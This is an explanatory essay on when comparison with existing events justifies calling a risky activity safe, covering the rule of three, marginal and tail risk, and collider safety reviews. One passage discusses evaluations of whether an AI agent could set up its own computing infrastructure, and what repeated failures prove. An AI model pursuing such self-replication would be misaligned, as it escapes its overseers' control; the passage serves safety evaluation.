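# When comparison with existing events justifies calling a risky activity safe

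## The argument and its three forms

People who want to do something risky often defend it by comparing it with a baseline, meaning similar events that already happen or the existing state of the world. They conclude that the activity is safe, or at least safe enough to permit. People make this argument in physics, virology and AI policy as well as in daily life, and debates about it keep returning to the same few cases.

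The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create something that could destroy the Earth, such as a stable microscopic black hole. CERN asked five physicists to review the question. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) pointed to cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with enough energy to match an LHC collision. That is as many collisions as about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would produce, "and the planet still exists". CERN told the public that whatever the LHC will do, "Nature has already done many times over". The physicists Hut and Rees first used this cosmic-ray argument in 1983.

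Some laboratories collect or alter dangerous viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin, in the hope of preventing one. An accident at one of these laboratories could start a pandemic. A defender of the work can answer that pandemics happen naturally anyway, and that many laboratories already handle dangerous pathogens.

AI models answer questions about chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of the answers might help a person build a weapon. The usual reply is that the same person could have searched the web. In its February 2025 safety framework, for instance, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools "such as internet search" (reprinted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Uplift is how much using an AI model improves a person's performance at a task, compared with a stated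 baseline.

These replies rest on very different facts. The physicists need a baseline in which nothing went wrong, so one planet visibly destroyed by a cosmic ray would refute their argument. Someone who compares an AI model with web search can admit that people have used the web to do harm, because they claim only that the model changes little. Natural pandemics have killed many millions of people, so they can't serve as evidence that new viruses are harmless.

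### What each form has to establish

The *no-harm form* of the argument is that comparable events have happened many times without disaster, so the activity is harmless. A lorry driver might use it at an old bridge, reasoning that lorries just as heavy have crossed every day for forty years and the bridge has held, so this one can cross too. The driver has to be right that the crossings are similar. A lorry with the same weight on fewer axles strains the bridge differently, and so does one that follows close behind another. It must also be true that the bridge never failed and that people would have noticed if it had. If both points hold, the conclusion is strong, because it covers all of the danger.

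The collider case rests on this form, and the similarity between the events is the part that needs the most support. Ellis and colleagues concede that the circumstances are "not directly comparable". A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so any new particle it made would tend to fly on at high speed. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a new particle made there would tend to move slowly and have more chance of staying in the Earth. This difference remains however many past collisions there have been.

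In the *small-addition form*, the baseline already includes harm, and the claim is that the activity adds little to it. For example, a household that wants to install a wood stove in a smoky valley town might argue that five hundred stoves already burn there and one more will make no detectable difference. To support this, the household has to estimate the town's total harm with and without its stove and show that the difference is small. Citing the existing stoves is not enough, because the new one might burn something much worse than wood.

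Even if a household correctly estimates that it adds little pollution, the air is still as bad as it was. If two hundred more households correctly reason the same way, the air gets much worse. Williams and colleagues, who work on AI governance, raise the same worry about AI developers, since each company may reasonably judge its own contribution to be small while the total grows.

The web-search comparison takes the small-addition form. Proof that search engines had helped terrorists would refute a no-harm argument, but not this one. It would fail if evidence showed that people do much better with a model than with a search engine at the tasks that matter for serious harm. Showing that the information is already online doesn't rule this out, because finding it, understanding it and using it are separate steps, and a model may help with all of them.

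In the *equal-treatment form*, someone argues that an activity should be allowed because people already accept a comparable risk. Suppose a teenager who cycles to school through heavy traffic asks to take up rock climbing, and shows that climbing injures fewer people per hour. Even if the figures are right, the parents may still refuse. Perhaps they allow the cycling because no bus goes to the school, which is no reason to allow climbing. Or perhaps they never thought about the risk of cycling, and could respond consistently by forbidding both. So the person making the argument needs to show that the two risks are similar in size, that people had a good reason to accept the first, and that this reason also applies to the second.

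Defences of pathogen research mix the small-addition and equal-treatment forms, often in a single sentence. "Nature will produce pandemics anyway" may mean that laboratory accidents would add little to the expected death toll. A critic can answer that claim with accident rates and estimates of how far an escaped virus would spread. The sentence may also mean that people who live with the threat of natural pandemics have no grounds to object to a smaller threat from laboratories. Accident rates alone cannot answer that claim, because it depends on whether living with a threat amounts to consenting to it. Since the two claims need different answers, a speaker who switches between them is hard to rebut.

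A narrower version of the argument avoids some of this trouble by comparing similar activities. As Williams and colleagues note, people in biosecurity sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, whereas work with a novel pathogen would introduce new risks. This reasoning does not justify the experiments that cause the most worry, in which researchers make a virus that no other laboratory has.

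### Absolute, marginal and tail risk

Much of the confusion comes from using "risk" for different quantities. *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm, or the probability of disaster, with no baseline subtracted. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with the activity and the risk at a stated baseline. *Tail risk* is the risk of rare events far more harmful than the typical one.

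An invented example shows how much these can differ. Floods in a river valley kill an average of 20 people a year. A dam would control the ordinary floods and cut those deaths to 14 a year. But it would also have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 50,000 people, or 5 expected deaths a year.

- The absolute risk with the dam is 14 + 5 = 19 expected deaths a year.
- Against the valley as it stands, the marginal risk is 19 − 20 = −1. The dam seems to save one life a year.
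- Against a valley with levees and warning sirens, which we may suppose would hold deaths to 8 a year, the marginal risk of the very same dam is 19 − 8 = +11.
- The tail risk has gone from nothing to a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50,000 people at once.

The chance of a burst within the first century is about 1%, so after a hundred years the valley's records would almost certainly show that the dam had cut deaths by six a year and done no harm. Anyone who judged the dam by its typical year, or by its record, would miss the possibility of a burst, which is the part of the risk that most needs an argument.

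The no-harm form, when it succeeds, shows that the absolute risk is very low. The small-addition form concerns only marginal risk, so it can succeed even when the absolute risk is unacceptable, and it is a mistake to read a small marginal risk as a small absolute risk. The equal-treatment form usually compares the absolute risk of the new activity with that of an old one. People use marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, which makes absolute risk hard to quantify, while a comparison can still be meaningful when neither total is known with confidence. Williams and colleagues give this reason and call the use of marginal risk generally sensible.

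An older dispute is about whether expected deaths are the right measure, and in particular whether a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate deaths. Linnerooth-Bayer takes up that question in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* and observes that most people who die prematurely do not die in collective disasters. This is a fair argument against spending everything on spectacular dangers, but a weaker one against spending on a danger that could kill everybody.

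In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) avoid the dispute in the collider case by assuming only that a risk of harm is at least as bad as the expected loss. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people they took to be alive, so a probability *p* of that outcome is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × *p* certain deaths. That is 6.5 deaths at a probability of one in a billion, and 6,500 at one in a million. Both figures leave out the future generations who would never be born. Calling the disaster "extremely unlikely" therefore does not by itself settle the collider case, because a probability that looks negligible can still represent a great many lives.

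### Risks that society already tolerates

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to turn something like the equal-treatment form into a method. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* starts from the idea that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and drawbacks of technology by trial, error and correction. If that is so, analysts can infer how much risk the public will accept from accident statistics, without asking people. They call this the method of revealed preferences, because it uses what people have done as evidence of what they want.

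Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the deaths they caused, and drew three tentative conclusions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a sport, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people would accept seemed to grow roughly with the third power of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And the ordinary risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a "psychological yardstick" for judging other risks. For example, as more people travelled by car, the risk of car travel had fallen until it was just below the risk from disease, and Starr thought this probably represented a true judgement by society.

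The disease yardstick is an example of the equal-treatment form in practice, and Starr applied it even to war. Assuming that society expected some long-range benefit from the war then under way, Starr found that the risk to society as a whole was not substantially different from the average risk from disease. But an average over the whole population is a poor measure of the risk to the people who were fighting.

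Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations on Starr's own data and did not reproduce his pattern. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8th power of the benefit. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of which was natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Without that point, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. The two fitted curves crossed, so they could not differ by a constant factor of a thousand. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method. They also suggested that car travel, which rose about sevenfold while incomes rose about fourfold, may have grown because more people could afford to drive.

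Starr was cautious about the results. In a letter of December 1969 to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he described an article that drew accepted levels of risk from fatality records as a "tentative attempt", and Otway and Cohen blamed later readers for treating the results as "quasi-laws". The main weakness, which better data would not have fixed, is that accident records show how many people died but not what people believed about the danger when they took it on, or what else they could have chosen. Otway and Cohen point out that people made many of these past decisions on imperfect information.

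Trial and error is also poorly suited to tail risk. A society can learn from car crashes because they happen often and leave nearly everyone alive to change the rules, but it cannot learn this way from a disaster that happens once and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. Even if Starr was right about cars and aeroplanes, the method has little to offer on colliders or engineered pandemics.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues examined this family of methods in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). Alongside revealed preferences, they considered *natural standards*, which base the limit on levels found in nature instead of on one society's habits. A regulator might, for instance, allow a power station to expose its neighbours to some fraction of the radiation they already receive from rocks and space. This approach is attractive because natural levels don't depend on who held power in the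 past or whose deaths went uncounted. But natural radiation may itself do harm, and the power station's share adds to it. A newly invented chemical may also have no natural level to copy.

Their more basic objection is that the existence of a risk does not show that anyone judged it acceptable. They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option brings some risk along with its benefits, and the best one available may carry a risk that everybody would prefer to avoid. Someone who drives to work has accepted driving, given the job and the lack of a train. That choice is some evidence of how the driver weighs danger against convenience, though weaker evidence than Starr hoped for.

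Nobody chose natural hazards such as earthquakes or influenza over a safer alternative, and societies spend heavily on building codes and vaccines to reduce the harm. This counts against the equal-treatment half of the case for pathogen research. People endure natural pandemics because they have not found a way to stop them, while a government can stop a laboratory experiment by refusing permission. The objection does not affect the small-addition half, which depends on how much the research adds to the existing risk.

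## How much a record of harmless events can prove

The claim that an activity is harmless, or adds little harm, is numerical, and school mathematics is enough to check it. Medicine has a standard way to check claims of no harm. As keyhole surgery spread, surgeons began to report series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a series can still happen. A series without a given complication shows only that the chance of it is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of operations.

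### The rule of three

Suppose that every event in a record has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that no event's outcome affects another's. Each event then has a chance 1 − p of passing harmlessly, and the chance that all N events do so is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls as p rises. This chance is 5% when (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so Np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/N.

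The *rule of three* says that if N independent trials pass without a disaster, the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. If a hundred operations pass without a death, for example, the risk of death is below about 3% per operation, with the same confidence. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

"95% confidence" means that if the true chance were worse than the bound, a clean record would turn up no more than 5% of the time (Salako and Zhao 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true chance is below the bound. Anyone who finds 5% too high for a catastrophe can require 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 4.6/N. Some published bounds on collider risks used a less strict standard, 1/N. In a later note to *A critical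 look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a risk of that size would leave a clean record 37% of the time, so the clean record is hardly evidence against it.

The total risk of n further events is at most n times the risk of each, so a record of N harmless events puts the total below about 3n/N. This is reassuring only if n is much smaller than N. If 3,000 patients try a drug and none suffers liver failure, the risk per patient is below about 1 in 1,000. Once a million people take the drug, the same bound allows up to 1,000 cases. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), AI models have this problem too, because so many people use them that behaviour too rare to show up in testing will still occur after release.

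An upper bound limits how large a risk could be without estimating its actual size. A bound of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with a true risk of zero, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new substance to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new substance's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one.

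Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the record with what doctors already believed. They start with an expected risk equal to the old substance's and a 95% chance that the true risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, they put the chance that the next one will react at 0.022%. That estimate is more useful for choosing between the two substances, but it depends heavily on the initial belief that they are similar, which is what is in dispute in an argument from comparison. For catastrophes, Kent proposes a stricter test, asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was equal to the bound. If we wouldn't, the bound alone is not reassuring enough.

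### Which past events count

A past event counts as a trial of the new activity only if it matches that activity in every respect that affects the harm. The share of past events that match is the *equivalent fraction*, f. Only fN of the N past events count, so the bound on the total risk becomes 3n/(fN).

Suppose a million lorries have crossed the old bridge safely. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the risk of one more crossing. But if the next lorry carries its weight on unusually few axles, and only 300 of the million did the same, the comparable fraction f is 0.0003 and the bound rises to 1%. If no such lorry has crossed, f is zero and the record gives no bound.

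The effect is just as strong when the numbers are very large, such as a baseline of N = 10²⁰ harmless events and a plan for n = 10¹¹ new ones.

- If f = 1, every past event counts, and the bound is 3 × 10¹¹ / 10²⁰ = 3 × 10⁻⁹, or 3 in a billion.
- If f = 10⁻⁶, only 10¹⁴ past events count, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻³, or 3 in a thousand.
- If f = 0, the formula divides by zero. The record is compatible with any risk, including certain disaster.

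If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the first bound allows about 20 expected deaths and the second about 20 million. All three cases use the same record and differ only in which events are judged to be alike.

That judgement has to come from theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, argues that data alone can never establish a bound of this kind, and that we need at least as much confidence in the theory as in the bound. RHIC, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, collides gold nuclei. Kent notes that the Moon's long exposure to cosmic rays gives no useful bound if we count only collisions between nuclei that heavy.

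The definition of f mentions only the respects that affect the harm, so the colour of the lorry, for example, doesn't matter. It is restricted in this way because no two events are alike in every detail, and a critic could otherwise always get f = 0 by insisting on an exact match. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made a similar complaint when they reviewed RHIC's safety, writing in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". A critic who says that f is zero should name a difference and explain how it could lead to disaster, and a defender who says that f is one should explain why the known differences don't matter.

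The argument can still work with a small f if N is large enough. One fear about RHIC was that a collision might change empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues compared RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones and obtained an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk. When they counted only nuclei about as heavy as gold, the number of natural collisions fell by a factor of ten billion, but the bound was still 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

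### Visibility, independence and unchanged conditions

Even when the past events are of the right kind, the rule of three assumes that people would have seen a disaster if one had happened. If they would have noticed only one disaster in ten, N events with no observed disaster count as only N/10, and the upper bound on the risk is ten times higher. For a medical study that reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A six-month trial cannot rule out a side effect that takes two years to appear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) adds that researchers may define harms less precisely than the benefits they set out to measure. If doctors in a trial apply different criteria for liver damage, for example,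 the errors tend to hide a real effect.

The rule also requires the events to be independent, and the bound can be badly wrong if they aren't. Salako and Zhao model failures that can cluster in systems that must respond correctly on demand, such as the software that protects a nuclear power station. Suppose a system fails on 1 demand in 100 on average, but each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in runs of about 100, with about 9,900 successes between runs. Salako and Zhao's formula gives this system about an 89% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if its failures were independent. If every failure guaranteed another on the next demand, 1,000 successes would provide no more evidence of safety than one.

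A record of harmless events is also limited when the same hidden condition governs all of them, because it is evidence only about cases where that condition holds. If ten thousand lorries cross a bridge safely in one dry summer, that is strong evidence that the bridge is safe in dry summers, but it doesn't show whether the bridge would be safe in a flood.

The planned events may not be independent either. Evaluators sometimes test whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, could complete a dangerous project such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. They divide the project into stages and start the agent several times at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what it proves if the agent fails every time.

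Suppose the project has four stages and the agent fails all ten tests at each. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the project stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual stages. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. With resets, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as it does in the formula 3n/N. When progress is kept, the agent needs just one success at each stage, so the risk grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of attempts, and doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about sixteen. Both results assume that the agent would do no better in real use than in the tests, and the tests do not check that assumption.

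Finally, conditions must not have become more dangerous since the record began. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes was constant, the rule of three puts it below about 1 in 67,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a much more cautious bound of 1 in 14,000, because at that yearly risk humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. But the paper says that the record offers no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war.

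### Adding to harm and replacing it

The arithmetic is different in the small-addition form of the argument because the baseline already does harm. Suppose baseline events happen R times a year and each causes expected harm H, while the new activity happens r times a year and causes expected harm h each time. The total expected harm per year is RH + rh. The argument is that rh is small compared with RH.

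Anyone who is free to choose the baseline can make the percentage increase in harm as small as they like. Suppose that each of the 500 wood stoves in the smoky valley causes 0.02 expected deaths a year, or 10 in total. One more stove adds 0.02, an increase of 0.2%. If its owner compares it with all the stoves in the country instead, the percentage is far smaller, but the stove still causes 0.02 expected deaths a year.

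People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed justifying collider risks with an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of human extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at about 1 in a billion a year. With 6 billion people alive, an artificial risk of that size would add 6 expected deaths a year to those from asteroids. Kent answered the test with the extreme example of an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. It would add less than 0.02% to the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year, but it would get little sympathy if it argued that its victims were "lost in the noise".

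The total falls only if the new activity replaces something worse. If it prevents s baseline events a year, the total becomes (R − s)H + rh, which is lower than before only when sH is greater than rh. If a household replaces an old stove with a cleaner one that causes 0.005 expected deaths a year, the valley's total falls from 10 to 9.985. If the household had no stove before, the total rises to 10.005, even though the average stove in the valley is now cleaner. A defender of the new stove therefore has to show both that it is safer than the old ones and that an old stove will go out of use because of it.

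### Why short records miss the worst events

These formulas require the expected harm per event, which we can estimate by averaging the harm from past events. This works when harm varies little, but it can fail badly when harm is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large harms are not much rarer than large ones.

The average death toll in a record of past epidemics is probably lower than the true average, since a limited record is unlikely to include the worst that could happen. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) collected death tolls for 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years, each with more than 1,000 victims. The median toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. After fitting a curve to the largest epidemics and capping the toll at the world's population, the paper estimated a mean of 7 million.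 *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the same method to wars and found a corrected mean almost three times the observed one when smaller wars were included.

Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate is that an epidemic ten times as deadly as another very large one is only about four times rarer, so the deadlier kind adds more to the expected number of deaths. They conclude that it is a mistake to compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which never suddenly kill a thousand times the usual number. Their estimate is rough because they fitted the curve to only about 25 epidemics. With a normal margin of error, the deadlier kind could be anywhere from two to nearly fifty times rarer. At the upper end of that range, the largest epidemics would no longer account for most of the expected deaths.

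The rule of three gives the length of record needed to rule out disasters of a given frequency. If a disaster happens on average λ times a year, a record of T years will contain none with probability e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A clean record of T years therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, disasters more common than about once in T/3 years, and is weak evidence against rarer ones. Sixty years without a disaster are decent evidence against a kind that comes every 20 years on average. But if a disaster comes every thousand years on average, 94% of sixty-year records would contain none, and a record would have to cover about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of including one.

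In March 2011 a tsunami far higher than the designers had allowed for struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that the operator and the regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. Besides written history, that evidence included deposits left by a tsunami in the year 869. *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) describes how geologists surveyed these deposits and used them to estimate the size of the earthquake that caused the tsunami. The 2011 earthquake was larger than that estimate.

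A short record can leave out a large risk. In an invented example, chemical plants A and B each have small accidents that kill two people in a typical year, but plant B also stores a gas that could escape and kill a whole town.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a typical year | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly chance of a major gas release | none | 1 in 500 |
| Deaths in a major release | none | 20,000 |
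| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 2 + 40 = 42 |

Plant B has a 90% chance of going fifty years without a major release, and its record would then look just like plant A's. Fifty years without a major release show only that the chance of one is below about 6% a year, which could still mean 1,200 expected deaths a year. To show from records alone that releases add fewer than two expected deaths a year, plant B's owners would need about 30,000 years without one. They could pool fifty years of records from 600 plants, but only if those plants matched plant B in everything that affects a release and no shared fault could make many of them fail together. Otherwise they need a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the tanks hold too little gas to reach the town.

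## Cosmic rays and heavy-ion colliders

### Vacuum decay

Hut and Rees published the cosmic-ray argument in 1983 to address the fear that an accelerator might destroy the vacuum. To a physicist, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill empty space. But the fields may be resting in a higher-energy state, separated from a lower one by a barrier, like a ball in a hollow partway down a hill. Physicists call such a vacuum *metastable*, and the change to the lower state *vacuum decay*. The decay would begin in a small bubble and spread at nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the particles of ordinary matter would have different properties, and nothing we know would survive.

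Most bubbles would collapse at once. A bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, because the space inside has dropped to a lower-energy state, but forming its surface takes energy. If the surface requires σ per unit area and the interior releases ε per unit volume, a thin-walled bubble of radius R has energy 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε. This energy rises with R until R = 2σ/ε and then falls, so a smaller bubble shrinks and a larger one grows without limit. The worry was that a violent enough collision might make a bubble larger than that.

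Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce collisions of up to about a million GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton), and that future accelerators might exceed this. Those collisions could not show that such accelerators would be safe, so Hut and Rees counted collisions between two cosmic rays in deep space, which can release 10¹¹ GeV, about seven million times as much as a proton collision at the LHC.

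Hut and Rees estimated how often such rays collide in a given volume, and multiplied by the volume and age of the region from which a bubble could have reached us. There is only about one ray of that energy in every cube of space 38,000 km on a side, but the estimate still came to about 100,000 collisions over ten billion years. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, repeated the estimate with newer measurements and got only a few thousand, because the most energetic rays are rarer than Hut and Rees had assumed.

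By the rule of three, a few thousand harmless collisions put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the risk per collision. That bound would be too weak to show that a machine making billions of collisions at 10¹¹ GeV was safe. Real colliders run at much lower energies, where natural collisions are far more common, so the bound on vacuum decay at RHIC was much lower.

The cosmic-ray argument is strong for vacuum decay because the differences between nature and a collider hardly matter. A bubble of new vacuum would spread however fast the colliding particles were moving, and it would not need to stop inside a planet. It could also have reached us from anywhere in the observable past, so the record covers far more than the Earth or the Moon. The argument is complicated by the fact that a bubble that reached the Earth would have left nobody to notice it. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the record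 for vacuum decay because they thought it hard to give a compelling bound from theory alone.

Later work has clarified the limits of the cosmic-ray record. Measurements of the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, suggest that our vacuum may be metastable. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that a growing bubble would need about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed into one spot. A collision between two particles is extremely unlikely to produce that many at once, so Strumia concludes that cosmic-ray collisions are safe, even though there may have been vastly more of them than Hut and Rees counted. The number may be higher because cosmic rays probably crowd together near the objects that accelerate them and collide there much more often than in open space.

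A thousand cosmic rays have never met at one point with the necessary energy. A machine that focused that many particles on one spot would have no natural precedent, so the equivalent fraction f would be zero. Strumia calls such machines futuristic and unrealistic. One design uses electrons with energies above 10¹⁰ GeV, more than a million times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beams.

Very small black holes might trigger vacuum decay more easily. In *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018) found that such black holes could trigger it in some theories with an extra dimension of space. In the cases they studied, black holes from a collider could not do so, but black holes from cosmic-ray collisions might. Mack and McNees used this to rule out some versions of the theories, in which cosmic rays would have made such black holes and the vacuum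 would already have decayed. Strumia doubts that black holes speed up the decay enough to matter.

Physicists still disagree about whether technology could, in principle, trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, approached 105 experts and received 20 replies. The respondents' average estimates were a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could trigger its decay. On the second question, eleven respondents answered 0%, and four people gave the reason that decay would already have happened naturally. Five answered 90% or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows. Stone and colleagues say that the results have no bearing on existing or planned colliders. Some physicists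 who declined to take part had feared that the press would suggest otherwise.

### Strangelets

RHIC raised a different fear in 1999, shortly before it was due to start. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the controversy seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek, trying to calm people who were worried about black holes, mentioned another possibility, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three colleagues for the safety review that the laboratory used to justify going ahead.

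Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, a third, heavier kind. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so having three kinds lets more of them occupy low-energy states. A strangelet might therefore have less energy than an ordinary nucleus with the same number of quarks. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into strangelets by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to become strange at the same moment.

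Jaffe and colleagues set out four conditions for a disaster and gave reasons to doubt each.

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches have found no sign of any.
- A lump small enough to come out of a collision must last long enough to stop in the surrounding matter. Surface effects tend to make small lumps unstable.
- A collision must be able to make such a lump. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.
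- The most stable form must have a negative electric charge. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so a lump should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make its charge positive.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, becoming positive. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. The whole planet might become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

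Some of the conditions conflict. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need about 12 strange quarks to have a charge of +4, but 22 to have a charge of −1, and the collision would have to supply all of them. Stronger forces between the quarks could make strange matter negatively charged, but they would also tend to break it apart. Using a model they considered favorable to strangelet production, Jaffe and colleagues estimated a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever make a negatively charged strangelet of this size. But physicists could not reliably calculate the properties of strange matter, so both groups also looked for evidence in nature.

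### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. Cosmic rays, some of them iron nuclei, have struck it for about five billion years. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets that survived, the Moon would have turned into strange matter.

As with the LHC, the comparison is difficult because the products move at different speeds. A strangelet that formed in the middle of a RHIC collision would be almost stationary, but one that formed when a cosmic ray hit the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet has a fair chance of surviving such an impact only below about a tenth of the speed of light.

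Jaffe and colleagues assumed that some strangelets would form at the slow end of the range, with nearly the same velocity as the struck nucleus. They considered several versions of this assumption and allowed for the least favourable by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. They compared the result with RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. In the table, "gold" includes all nuclei of about that weight, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

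| Collisions that count | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Upper bound on RHIC's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |
| Gold on gold | too few to use | – | none |

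These bounds use the 1/N standard, so the rule of three would make them three times as high. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the bound in the top row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold.

Dar and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that strangelets form only in the middle of a collision, in which case the Moon provides no evidence. They therefore considered collisions in space, where two heavy cosmic rays of similar energy sometimes meet almost head-on, much as nuclei do in a collider. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly. The galaxy's magnetic field would keep it nearby, and thin gas would bring it to rest within about five million years. When that gas later collapsed into a star, the star would contain the strangelet and would eventually be destroyed by it in an explosion like a supernova.

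Let p be the chance that one gold collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The calculation then has four steps.

- Over ten billion years, natural collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
- A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
- A galaxy of 25 billion stars that live for ten billion years would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year.
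- A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if half as many again were of a completely new kind. Strangelets therefore destroy fewer than 2.5 × 10⁻³ stars a year.

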